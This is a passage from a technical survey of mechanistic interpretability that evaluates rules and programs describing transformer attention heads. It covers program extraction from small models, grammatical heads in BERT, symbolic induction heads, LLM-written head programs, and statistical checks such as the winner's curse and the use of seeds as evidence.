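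The 90% criterion applies to the pruned program, and the later simplifications sometimes reduced the match. The match fell from 94% to 86% for one program that counts upwards from one number to another, and from 92% to 80% for a program that finds the majority bit in three interleaved strings. The library covered only 34% of the attention operations in the published programs. For the rest, a person has to read the rule off a table of learned scores.

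### Which models had short programs

The models were small versions of GPT-2 with one, two or four layers. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in models that still worked on the longer inputs, because earlier theoretical work had linked short programs to this ability. For each task they kept the model that performed best on the longer inputs.

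On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised to longer inputs, and the method extracted a program from every such model that was kept. The method failed on the other three tasks: copying strings with many repeated tokens, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Models were also trained on 17 formal languages, where the task is to predict which tokens may come next. Models generalised on 14 of these languages, and the method succeeded on nine of the 14. It failed on the three languages where the models didn't generalise.

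Three of the nine successes are very easy cases, where the extracted program doesn't use attention at all. In strings of a's followed by b's, then c's, d's and e's, for example, the current letter determines which letters may follow, so a lookup table is enough. The method failed on five of the models that generalised. All five depended on the nonlinear part of LayerNorm, which the method can't represent, so they may contain simple mechanisms that it misses.

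The programs also had to match the models on long inputs, including ones where some models made erratic mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100, and compared programs with them only on the shorter inputs. Three now yielded a program and three still didn't. The link between generalising and having a short program is probably real, but part of it comes from requiring the program to reproduce a failing model's errors.

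When extraction works, it can produce a far shorter program than direct translation does. The direct translation of a model with four layers of four heads, trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, has 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. The pruned program averages all the tokens seen so far, uses each letter's share as its score, and predicts the letter with the highest score. The direct translation of a one-layer model for the same task had 56 lines, and pruning it produced essentially the same program.

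### The copying and sorting rules

For copying a string in which no token repeats, the core of the extracted program is the RASP induction rule from earlier, plus a line that copies the token at the chosen position:

```
preceding = aggregate(previous_token, tokens)
induction = select(preceding, tokens, ==)
next      = aggregate(induction, tokens)
```

The separator between the original and the copy needs a special case because the first token to copy follows the start symbol, not an earlier separator. The model had two layers with one head each, and the final program matched it on 94% of inputs. The result confirms a prediction by Zhou and colleagues, who had proposed this mechanism for the task before anyone extracted it from a model.

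The sorting model had one layer with one head. It received a list such as 10, 15, 4, 9 and then wrote out the sorted version one number at a time. Its score table favours numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the scores fall as the numbers get larger. Written as an attention rule, this is:

```
next_larger(i):  among all j < i with tokens[j] > tokens[i],
                 the j whose token is smallest
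```

At the separator, the head attends to the smallest number in the list. With the start symbol at position 0, the rule works as follows:

| Query position | Token | Larger numbers in view | Rule's choice | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | separator | – | 3 (the smallest number) | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 9, 10, 15 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 10, 15 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| 9 | 15 | none | no position | end symbol |

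In the last row, the head spreads its attention widely because no number is larger than 15. The MLP uses this spread as the signal to stop. A rule with a fallback position would therefore misdescribe the head in the case where the MLP depends on it having no target. The final program matched the model on 90% of inputs, so it is a good but incomplete account of the model.

This rule has little in common with either of the sorting methods that Weiss and colleagues found or wrote, but their models filled in all the positions at once, while this one could build on the last number it had written. Even one-layer transformers probably don't all sort the same way.

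Training can also change a model's method without changing its accuracy. Huang and colleagues extracted programs from two points in one training run, in which a model learned to copy strings where no *pair* of adjacent tokens repeats. At step 3,300, the model compared the current token and the token before it separately, then added the two scores. By the end of training, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and the head compared those variables. Accuracy was nearly perfect at both points. Both programs select the position that follows the earlier occurrence of the current pair, so testing an attention rule that specifies this position wouldn't show which program the model uses.

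### Brackets without matching

Huang and colleagues also trained models on sequences of one type of bracket with a limited nesting depth. The program for a maximum depth of four is among their simplest. One head attends equally to every token so far, and an MLP compares the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start symbol.

Averages give the depth divided by the number of tokens read, and the start symbol's share lets the model recover the depth. After the start symbol and the brackets `(()`, the shares are 1/4 for the start symbol, 1/2 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. The opening share minus the closing share is 1/4, which equals the start symbol's share, so the depth is 1. The model allows another opening bracket if this difference is less than four times the start symbol's share. It allows a closing bracket if the difference is positive, and the end of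 the string if it is zero.

Counting brackets is enough to solve this task, so the rule "attend to the last open bracket" would fail on this head even though the model succeeds. The extracted programs for maximum depths of 2 and 12 were more complicated because a head gave different weights to opening and closing brackets, and other lines corrected for the imbalance. Wen and colleagues' analysis of bracket models allows for this kind of variation.

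Attention to the first token sometimes carries information the model needs, as an example from a different language shows. The model had to allow a string of a's to end only when the number of a's was even. Its head attended to the start symbol and retrieved that symbol's position number, which varied because training started the numbering at random offsets. The MLP compared this number with the current position to decide whether the count was even. The model therefore depends on this head, even though the trivial rule `first_token` describes where it attends.

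### Ten seeds per task

For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in seed. A model counts as having generalised in the table if its accuracy was above 90% on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The pruned graph shows which heads and layers remain, but the program omits their location.

| Task | Models that generalised | Models with a program | Different graphs | Different programs |
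|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Count upwards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is the best case for an attention rule. Pruning the ten models left seven different graphs, but all seven reduced to the same program. The claim that the model averages all tokens equally held for all ten models, though a claim about a particular head would have failed on a new seed.

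The programs for the copying tasks varied more. For copying without repeated tokens, the seven extracted programs came in three versions. Huang and colleagues describe the programs from different seeds as often similar, and where two models had the same graph, their score tables had an average correlation of 0.94. For reverse copying, the correlation was 0.67. Some of this variety may come from the extraction rather than the models. They pruned each of 21 models with different penalties. For ten models, every successful run gave the same program, and for another seven, the graphs were larger or smaller versions of the published one.

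The results in the table also weaken the case for a link between generalising and having an extractable program. Two models for the interleaved task yielded programs although neither generalised, and three models that copied long strings without repeated pairs yielded none. Across all eight tasks, 56 of the 80 models generalised and 56 yielded a program, but they weren't always the same models.

### Induction on a grid

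In *Spatial Induction Heads* (October 2026), Kazemian, Xu and colleagues tested a rule that they derived from theory. They trained transformers on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change state in steps. Each automaton has a fixed rule that determines a cell's next state from the current states of its neighbourhood. In the simplest case, each cell is 0 or 1, and its neighbourhood is the cell itself and the cells to its left and right. This gives eight possible neighbourhoods and $2^8 = 256$ rules. The model sees the first few steps under an unknown rule and has to predict the rest.

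An ordinary induction head could look for earlier occurrences of the same neighbourhood, but the neighbouring cells aren't next to the prediction in the token sequence. Kazemian and colleagues therefore constructed a circuit with two stages:

1. **Gather.** In the first layer, each position attends to the cells it needs from the previous step.
2. **Match.** In the second layer, it attends to every earlier cell that had the same neighbourhood as the cell it has to predict, and averages those cells' states.

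On a row, a position at cell $z$ predicts cell $z+1$, which depends on cells $z$, $z+1$ and $z+2$ of the previous step. The position must also gather cell $z$'s own neighbourhood, so that later positions can use it as an example. Together that makes four cells, from $z-1$ to $z+2$. With 16 cells and a separator per step, they lie 15 to 18 tokens back. On a grid of six by six cells where each cell depends on itself and its four direct neighbours, there are eight cells to gather, scattered between 34 and 49 tokens back. (Both ranges ignore the edges, where neighbourhoods wrap around.)

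The construction needs an exception for the first step, whose cells are random and don't depend on a previous step. Suppose a row of eight cells starts with all 1s and the rule turns every cell to 0. When the model has predicted only one cell of the second step, the only real example of what follows three 1s is a 0. Without the exception, the circuit also counts the eight starting cells as examples, each with state 1, so it gives 1 a probability of 8/9, although the answer is 0. A hand-written rule without the exception would fail in the same way.

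Kazemian and colleagues trained two versions of a two-layer transformer. In the first layer, one version had a head for each cell to gather and no MLP, and the other had a single head followed by an MLP. They tested both on three kinds of automaton, using rules that the models hadn't seen in training. For deterministic rules, both versions predicted at least 99.99% of cells correctly. For random rules, their predictions had a KL divergence of at most 0.005 nats from the best possible estimate based on counting earlier examples.

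To test the attention rule, they measured attention mass on the predicted positions in 20,000 test sequences and reported substantial mass in every setting. The second-layer result needs a baseline, though. If all eight neighbourhoods in the simplest automaton are equally common, about an eighth of the eligible earlier cells match any given neighbourhood, so attention spread uniformly over the eligible cells would score about 12%.

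The first-layer measure is also less strict than the theory for models with several heads. The construction assigns one cell to each head, but the score sums each head's attention over the whole set of cells and then averages across heads. Heads that all attended to the same cell would therefore score as well as heads that divided the cells between them. The model's high accuracy makes that extreme case unlikely, since the model would lack information about most of the neighbourhood, but the score doesn't show which head reads which cell.

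Kazemian and colleagues then removed the attention to the predicted positions and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. As a control, they removed the attention to the same number of randomly chosen positions, averaging over three draws. In the first layer, the control positions came from the same step as the predicted cells. In the second layer, they were earlier cells with a different neighbourhood. Removing attention to the predicted positions reduced accuracy in all three kinds of automaton, while the random removals had little effect.

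This is good evidence that the models need the attention the theory describes, but showing that this attention is enough would require a replacement test. Comparing against the removal of random cells is also a weak test when a head concentrates its attention. If 95% of the weight is on the predicted cells, removing them scales the remaining 5% up twentyfold, so the head copies mostly irrelevant information. Removing random cells changes little because those cells had little weight.

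## Rules for attention heads in language models

If a transformer is trained only to sort numbers, that narrows down what its attention heads might be doing. Language models perform many tasks, so researchers need other sources of hypotheses. Some have used grammar, or a theory of how a model could handle abstract patterns. More recently, researchers have used another language model to write rules from the attention weights.

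### Grammatical relations

In 2019, two groups took their hypotheses from grammar. Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads with grammatical annotations of newspaper sentences. An earlier section gave five of their scores, including some where the best head barely beat the best fixed offset. For these relations the best head did better:

| From | To | Best BERT head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
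| Direct object | Its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary ("was") | The main verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessor | The noun possessed | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition | Its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject | Its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |

Each score covers a single relation, and no head was good at grammar in general. The best head found the governing word for 34.5% of all words, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always chooses the next word. Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the attention of all the heads, together with word vectors, and it reached 77%. BERT's attention seems to contain a lot of grammatical information, but this is spread over many heads, so a rule for one head can describe only a small part of it.

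Voita and colleagues ran a similar test on the part of English-Russian translation models that reads the English sentence. They trained one model on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, and another on film subtitles. Each cell gives the best head's accuracy and then the accuracy of the most common offset.

| From | To | WMT | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Its subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
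| Object | Its verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Verb | Its object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Adjective | Its noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adverb | Its verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The adjective scores are high in both columns, but in the subtitle model the head beats the offset by only one point. The best head for finding a verb's subject scores far higher in the subtitle model than in the WMT model. Voita and colleagues suspect that this is because subtitles contain a wider mix of "I", "you" and "they". Third-person subjects make up 91% of cases in the WMT data and 47% in the subtitles, so identifying the subject matters more for choosing a verb form when translating subtitles.

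Neither group tested a complete attention rule. "Direct objects attend to their verbs" doesn't cover words that aren't direct objects, and the scores leave those words out. A program would also need a parser to find the direct objects. Voita and colleagues used an automatic parser, so its mistakes affect the heads' scores. Clark and colleagues adjusted the rule for possessives, reasonably, to suit the head. The best BERT head linked the "'s" to the noun, whereas the annotations link the word before the "'s", and they counted the head's version as correct.

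A head can also be about as accurate as a program without following the program's rules. When linking a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention, BERT's best head was right 65% of the time. A hand-written system that tries exact word matches before looser ones was right 69% of the time. With these figures, both could have been right on as few as 34% of the mentions. Only a direct comparison of their choices, including their mistakes, would show whether the head behaves like the system.

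Voita and colleagues then tested which heads their models could do without. They attached a gate to each of the 48 heads in the part that reads English, added a penalty for open gates and continued training. With ten heads left, the WMT model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100. The subtitle model lost 0.25 points with four heads left. Heads with positional and grammatical roles tended to survive longest. Continued training lets the surviving heads take over some of what the removed heads did, so the removed heads may have been useful before. Still, the heads with readable rules seem to matter most in these models.

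### Predicted targets for abstract patterns

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) started from a theory and worked out where heads should attend if it were true. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made from random words and asked it to complete a third. In the ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first, so after "cat dog cat", "sun pen sun" and "map key", the right answer is "map". In the ABB pattern, the third word repeats the second. The model got 95% of these problems right.

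According to the theory, the model solves them in three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads work out each word's role in the pattern, such as "same as the first word". In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the two complete examples to predict the role of the missing word. In late layers, retrieval heads look up the actual word that has this role in the third example. Each stage implies a place to attend:

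| Type of head | Reads from | Target in ABA | Target in ABB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Third word of each complete example | First word of that example | Second word of that example |
| Symbolic induction | Last position of the prompt | Third word of each complete example | Third word of each complete example |
| Retrieval | Last position of the prompt | First word of the incomplete example | Second word of the incomplete example |

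To find the heads, Yang and colleagues used an experiment that doesn't depend on attention weights. They built pairs of prompts in which the same word plays different roles:

- **ABA:** cat dog cat, map key → map
- **ABB:** dog cat cat, key map → map

(The real prompts have two complete examples.) The third word is "cat" in both prompts, and the right answer is "map" in both. The researchers ran the second prompt, saved a head's output at the third word, and inserted it at the same position in the first prompt. If the head's output encodes only "cat", the model's prediction should not change. If it encodes "same as the second word", the prediction should shift towards "key", the second word of the incomplete example. This shift is the head's causal mediation score.

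The researchers averaged the attention patterns of the ten highest-scoring heads for each stage over 1,378 prompts of each kind. The averages largely matched the table. This is better evidence than a match between a rule and a head picked for its attention pattern, because the researchers selected these heads for what their outputs do. But an average over ten heads can match the prediction even if some of the individual heads don't, and the researchers judged the match from the averaged maps instead of computing an agreement rate for each head.

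The predicted targets also don't distinguish a symbol abstraction head from a simple duplicate-token head, which copies information about the word itself. The examples in a prompt never share words, so the only earlier copy of an example's third word is in that same example. Both heads would therefore attend to exactly the position that `same_token` selects. They differ in what they copy, which the rule doesn't describe.

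Similarly, symbolic induction heads have the same target in ABA and ABB, so a rule that names fixed positions in the prompt would also predict it. Such a rule could also describe the heads' stronger attention to the second example than to the first. Only the retrieval heads have a target that none of the simple rules from earlier sections would predict in both patterns.

Yang and colleagues scored every head for ordinary induction on repeated random tokens, and this score had only a 0.13 correlation with the score for symbolic induction. So most symbolic induction heads probably aren't ordinary induction heads. Across prompts, the outputs of symbol abstraction heads were similar mainly when the words had the same role, but the outputs for identical words also remained somewhat similar. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model implements an approximate version of the theory. Deleting the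 highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while deleting low-scoring heads in the same layers did so only when nearly all the heads were gone.

Later work has found similar heads elsewhere. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the same three stages in three families of models, and found them working before the models had seen enough examples to be accurate. A follow-up from November 2026, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, identifies three heads in the first layer of the model it studies that have the attention patterns and causal effects of symbol abstraction heads. This makes sense, because `same_token` needs nothing from an earlier layer.

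### Python programs written by a language model

The symbolic theory covers three types of head on one kind of prompt. Hayes and colleagues tried to find a program for every head in four models: BERT and GPT-2, with 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B, with 704, and Llama-3B, with 672. Their method works like this:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and record the head's attention.
2. Summarise the attention in a prompt. The summary sorts the weights from high to low, divides them into quarters, and lists a few pairs of tokens from each quarter.
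3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o to write a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a complete attention pattern. Each row has to sum to 1, and for GPT-2 and the Llama models no token may attend to a later one.
4. Put the programs for all heads into one library, score them on held-out text by intersection-over-union (IoU), and keep the best program for each head.

The library contains fewer than 1,000 programs. The process cost about $150, which is cheap compared with paying people to study 1,664 heads one at a time.

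The programs can use spaCy, a standard tool for grammatical analysis, to express rules such as "attend to the verb". However, its parser reads the whole sentence, including words after the query position, which a head in GPT-2 or Llama has no access to. The mask in step 3 stops a program from attending to later words, but the program can still use them to decide where to attend. A program that did this would describe something the head can't compute.

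The paper reports average IoU scores in two places:

| Model | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama-3B | 79% | – | – |

The abstract gives an overall average above 75%. Averaging the main-text figures over all heads gives 75.7%, which fits, but averaging over the three models gives 74%. The appendix scores are 7 or 8 points lower than the main text's, though both seem to measure how well the best program fits each head. A different set of test sentences or a smaller library could explain the gap. While it remains unexplained, the lower figures are safer to cite. For GPT-2, the appendix's IoU of 61% means about 24% of the attention is in the wrong place, compared with 18% for the main text's 69%.

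BERT had the worst fit, with low scores for most heads. Hayes and colleagues suggest that BERT's training task, filling in missing words using the text on both sides, leads to more complicated attention. BERT may also score lower partly because the test is easier for GPT-2 and the Llama models. Their causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so tokens near the start have few options. In an 11-token sentence like the one in the sample prompt, a random guess at the position would be right 27% of the time on average with a causal mask, compared with 9% without one.

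### Programs that fit other heads better

In GPT-2, the best program for a head was one written for a different head in 95.8% of cases, or all but six of 144 heads. In TinyLlama, the figure was 99.9%, or all but one of 704 heads. If the best program were drawn at random from a library of nearly 1,000, it would be the head's own about once in 1,000 cases, so TinyLlama's result is hardly better than chance.

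A program that predicts a head's attention on new text is a good description of that head, even if it was written for another one. Many programs in the library may also be near-duplicates with almost equal scores. But the result changes what the method demonstrates. The language model wrote a varied collection of plausible programs, and the match for each head came mostly from ranking them. The model usually didn't infer a head's behaviour from the summary of its attention. For TinyLlama, the programs written for a given head misplaced more than half of its attention on average. The winning program also needs a final score on text not used in the ranking.

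The sample prompt suggests one reason why the language model might miss a head's rule. It shows head 1 in GPT-2's first layer, which attends to copies of the current token wherever they are, as an earlier section described. The sample sentence contains no repeated words, and nearly every token gives itself more than 95% of its attention. The obvious program, "attend to yourself", therefore makes the same predictions as the head's actual rule. Other sentences in the full prompt may have contained repeats, but short, simple sentences are a poor way to tell these rules apart.

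Many of the winning programs do little more than attend to the first token. In Llama-3B, a few programs of this kind account for nearly all layers. Hayes and colleagues note that heads with the same type of program can still differ a lot, for example when a head usually attends to the first token but occasionally does something else. Those occasional cases are probably what people most want to understand, but a program can leave them out and still score highly. If a head places 88% of its attention on the first token, the one-line `first_token` rule gets an IoU of 79%, which equals the average for Llama-3B.

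### Replacing the heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues also replaced attention heads in the models with the programs, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16% across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, which is an increase of about 0.15 in loss. Heads with better-fitting programs tended to cause smaller increases when replaced. The models got worse at answering questions only after 30–40% of their heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs capture almost everything those heads do.

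I would expect a small loss to go unnoticed in these tests, because each benchmark had only 200 questions.

With accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points. Some models improved slightly when a few heads were replaced. Hayes and colleagues compare this to pruning, where removing unneeded parts can help a model. That is plausible, but it also suggests that the first heads replaced contributed little to answering these questions.

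As a control, they gave the heads programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that rests on the first token. This table shows the accuracy with 25% of heads replaced in this way, beside the accuracy of guessing:

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 26.8% | 28.7% | 27.7% |
| PIQA | 50% | 56.3% | 48.0% | 48.3% |
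| SciQ | 25% | 38.5% | 25.5% | 32.3% |
| ARC-Easy | about 25% | 31.0% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 37.0% | 36.2% | 36.8% |
| COPA | 50% | 52.7% | 55.3% | 52.3% |

With the wrong programs, the two larger models did little better than guessing, so the choice of program clearly matters. The true difference between right and wrong programs could be larger than measured, because the categories overlapped more than Hayes and colleagues had intended, and some of the "wrong" programs may have been partly right.

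But attention sinks could produce this result too. If a head attends mostly to the first token, the right program keeps its effect small, while a wrong program makes it copy real words into places where they don't normally go. Deleting the head also removes its effect, which would explain why the programs did no better than deletion in TinyLlama until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted, the level at which the 16% figure was measured. So for this model, the replacement results up to that level are mostly evidence that these heads can be turned off. The better evidence for the programs comes from higher levels of replacement, where they started to do better than deletion.

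Voita and colleagues found the reverse, that heads with readable rules were the hardest to remove without harming the model. The two studies probably differ because they chose their heads differently. Voita and colleagues looked for particular relations and excluded the end-of-sentence symbol, so a head that rests on that symbol couldn't qualify. IoU gives a program full credit for predicting where a head rests. A fairer test of the programs would start with heads whose deletion does serious damage and measure how much of that damage each program prevents.

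### Rules for parts of a head's output

One program per head may be too coarse, since a head can do several jobs. Friedman and colleagues therefore wrote rules for features, the recurring components of a head's output. They found the features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rebuild a vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. They used a dictionary of 2,048 features for each head in GPT-2-small.

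The basic rule is a skip-gram, a pair of tokens with any amount of text in between. For example, one first-layer feature becomes active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. The model's weights implement this skip-gram if the query "then" gives the key "If" a high attention score and the information the head copies from "If" increases the feature's activation.

The right pairs are hard to find because the input dictionary has 24,576 entries, which gives about 604 million possible pairs for every output feature. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 keys that increase the feature's activation the most and, for each key, the 100 queries that attend to it most strongly. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs, either by the weights alone or by how much each pair affected the feature on a small set of texts. About 100 skip-grams were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers needed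 more rules, and the rules still fit them less well.

The rules predicted well whether a feature was active, but the test only required them to distinguish the texts where it was most active from random texts where it was inactive. For the feature above, few random texts would end in "then", so a rule that ignored "If" might also do well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test rarely includes near misses, texts that look as if they should activate the feature but don't.

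Distractors produce such near misses. One feature described earlier becomes active when "com" attends to "://", but "twitter" can draw the attention away. "com" gives "twitter" an attention score of 0.097, compared with 0.079 for "://". The effect of "twitter" on the feature is only −0.007, while that of "://" is 0.119, so "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention from "://". The skip-gram rule "://" followed by "com" therefore identifies a real connection but wrongly predicts that the feature will be active when "twitter" draws the attention away.

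Friedman and colleagues report in one place that over a quarter of first-layer features have a distractor, and in another that over a third do. The share grows in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of texts that contain a feature's skip-gram also contain its distractor, so a rule that leaves out distractors could be right most of the time and still fail on a whole class of texts, such as links to Twitter.

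Simple rules also miss counting, as with the "games" feature from an earlier section. To see why a rule about one position can't capture this, suppose each "games" gets 20 times the attention of an ordinary token, and the text has 60 ordinary tokens:

| Copies of "games" | Attention on each copy | Total on all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The feature follows the total weight, which rises while the largest single weight falls. The rule "attend to the latest 'games'" would pick out one of the top positions every time but wouldn't show that the feature is getting stronger. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of counting, but their method searches for pairs of tokens, so it isn't well suited to finding more.

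### Explanations in words as predictors

Researchers can also test an explanation written in ordinary English by asking a language model to make predictions from it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys such descriptions, most of which concern neurons and SAE features. For attention heads, it describes a method that starts with a neuron that predicts a certain token, finds texts that strongly activate the neuron, identifies the heads responsible for the activation, and has a language model explain those heads. These explanations mainly describe when a head is useful, so they may not predict where it attends.

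He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tested predictions about individual positions. They first replaced each attention layer with Lorsa, a substitute made of thousands of much simpler heads, and trained it to reproduce the layer's output. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 Lorsa heads stand in for the 12 heads of each layer, and only 64 of them are active at any token. Each Lorsa head writes a single number $z_i$ at position $i$, which is a sum over the positions it reads from:

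$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\, v_j.$$

Here $v_j$ is also a single number, so $A_{i,j}v_j$ is the exact contribution of position $j$. A position with a large weight but a tiny $v_j$ contributes almost nothing, so most attention sinks have little effect.

In the first phase of the test, GPT-4o receives the token contributions in texts where the head is most active and writes a one-sentence explanation, without listing example words. In the second, it receives eight texts, four in which the head is very active and four random ones, and uses the explanation to predict each token's contribution on a scale from 0 to 10. In the example from the instructions, a head attends from each vowel to that vowel and earlier ones. For the letter "e" in the sequence a, b, c, d, e, the right prediction is 10 for "a" and "e", and 0 for the rest.

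He et al. compared the results with those for SAE features, using 100 heads or features for each layer and measure. Lorsa heads scored significantly higher in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. So the explanations work about as well for Lorsa heads as for SAE features, but this comparison doesn't establish how good either set is. A trivial explanation such as "this head attends to the previous token" would have been a useful baseline. For both Lorsa heads and SAE features, scores fell in deeper layers, perhaps because the heads there do more than one thing or because GPT-4o handles long-distance connections poorly.

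An English explanation is easier to write than a program, and it can express ideas that would be awkward to code, such as "words related to the presidency". But its predictions depend on the model that reads it. If the explanation is vague, GPT-4o can fill the gaps with its own sense of which words belong together, and a different model might fill them differently. A good score then partly reflects GPT-4o's judgment. A program makes the same prediction whoever runs it, so its errors can be attributed to the rule.

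Results from Lorsa also suggest that a rule for one ordinary head can miss work that several heads share. He and colleagues traced each Lorsa head back to the original heads that produce its output. About half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. One Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from heads 0 and 7 in layer 5. Both original heads perform induction in general, so the `induction` rule might fit each one well. But neither fit would show that the two heads share the work of predicting "you", and deleting only one head could make that work look less important than it is.

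## Rules that fit only one training run

A rule can describe one trained model accurately and fail on another trained in the same way. Even a careful analyst can write such a rule, because every step draws on the same model. The analyst picks a head, often because it seems to do something recognisable, studies its attention maps, writes a rule, adds exceptions for the positions where the rule fails, and keeps the variant with the highest score.

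In the seven-bracket example from earlier, the head followed the rule "attend to the last bracket still open" except at the final bracket, where it attended to that bracket's partner. Adding the exception "but a closing curly bracket attends to its partner" raises the agreement rate from 6/7 to 7/7. The exception might be an accident of this string, in which case it will fail on other strings. It might also be a real quirk of this head that holds on every string but comes from the random starting weights, which we could detect only with a new training run.

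*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much an analyst's choices can matter when the model and task stay the same. GPT-2-small had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with the right name. Mahale searched automatically for the circuit, the set of connections responsible, using 15,840 combinations of settings, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect. All the settings came from published code. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 48% placed it mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones.

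Part of this disagreement comes from comparing large circuits with small ones. But even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed about whether early, middle or late layers dominated, compared with 38% for random circuits. Holding the sample of prompts fixed barely reduced the disagreement, so more text of the same kind probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. These results come from circuit searches, but someone writing an attention rule also has to choose a score, a threshold and how to handle ties.

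### The best of twenty rules

Suppose an analyst writes 20 rules, each of which would match the head at 50% of positions in the long run, and tests each on 100 independent queries. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about

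$$50\% + 1.87 \times 5\% \approx 59\%.$$

Searching over heads has the same effect. The table gives the expected score of the best candidate when every candidate's true agreement is 50% and their scores are independent.

| Search | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, one head | 50% | 50% |
| 20 rules, one head | 59% | 53% |
| One rule, 144 heads | 63% | 54% |
| 20 rules, 144 heads | 67% | 56% |

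Twenty variants of one rule make mostly the same choices, so the real inflation is often smaller than this. But the candidate count should also include the ideas the analyst dropped after glancing at the attention maps, and nobody keeps track of those.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls this inflation the winner's curse and recommends validating the winner on independent data and reporting all outcomes. An attention rule is easy to validate on new queries. On 100 of them, the winning rule's expected score drops back to 50%.

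Another check is to run the same method on a copy of the network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. For attention rules, the check means repeating the whole search, over all the rules and all the heads, and comparing the best match in the random network with the best match in the trained one. Untrained heads tend to spread their attention widely, which makes this test fairly easy to pass, so the trivial baseline rules are still necessary.

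### Queries from the same text

The calculation above assumed 100 independent queries, but queries from one text aren't independent. In the string `([][][]`, with the start symbol at position 0, all three closing brackets should attend to position 1. If a head fails to detect the bracket there, it makes three errors with the same cause. Queries from the same passage of ordinary text also share a topic, repeated words and an attention sink.

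*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) deals with the same problem in tests that ask several questions about one passage. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which takes account of how strongly the scores within a passage go together. If they are perfectly correlated, each passage counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, each question counts separately. With $m$ queries per text and an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, $N$ queries are worth roughly

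$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the 100 queries come from five texts with 20 queries each, and $\rho$ is 0.3, they are worth only about 15. The standard deviation rises from 5 to 13 points, and the best of 20 worthless variants should now score about 74%. An analyst can avoid most of this by taking a few queries from each of many texts, and should never put queries from one text in both the selection set and the test set.

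### The seed as the unit of evidence

Running more text through a model can establish what one of its heads does to any precision, but not what training generally produces, because all the measurements come from one training run. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, observes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2-small typically don't know whether it exists in a model trained from a different seed.

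For a claim about training, each seed is one observation. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible seeds gives a model in which the rule holds. The probability that it holds in all $n$ randomly chosen seeds is $p^n$. Values of $p$ that make this less than 5% are hard to reconcile with the result, so the 95% lower bound is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Seeds tested, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
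|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
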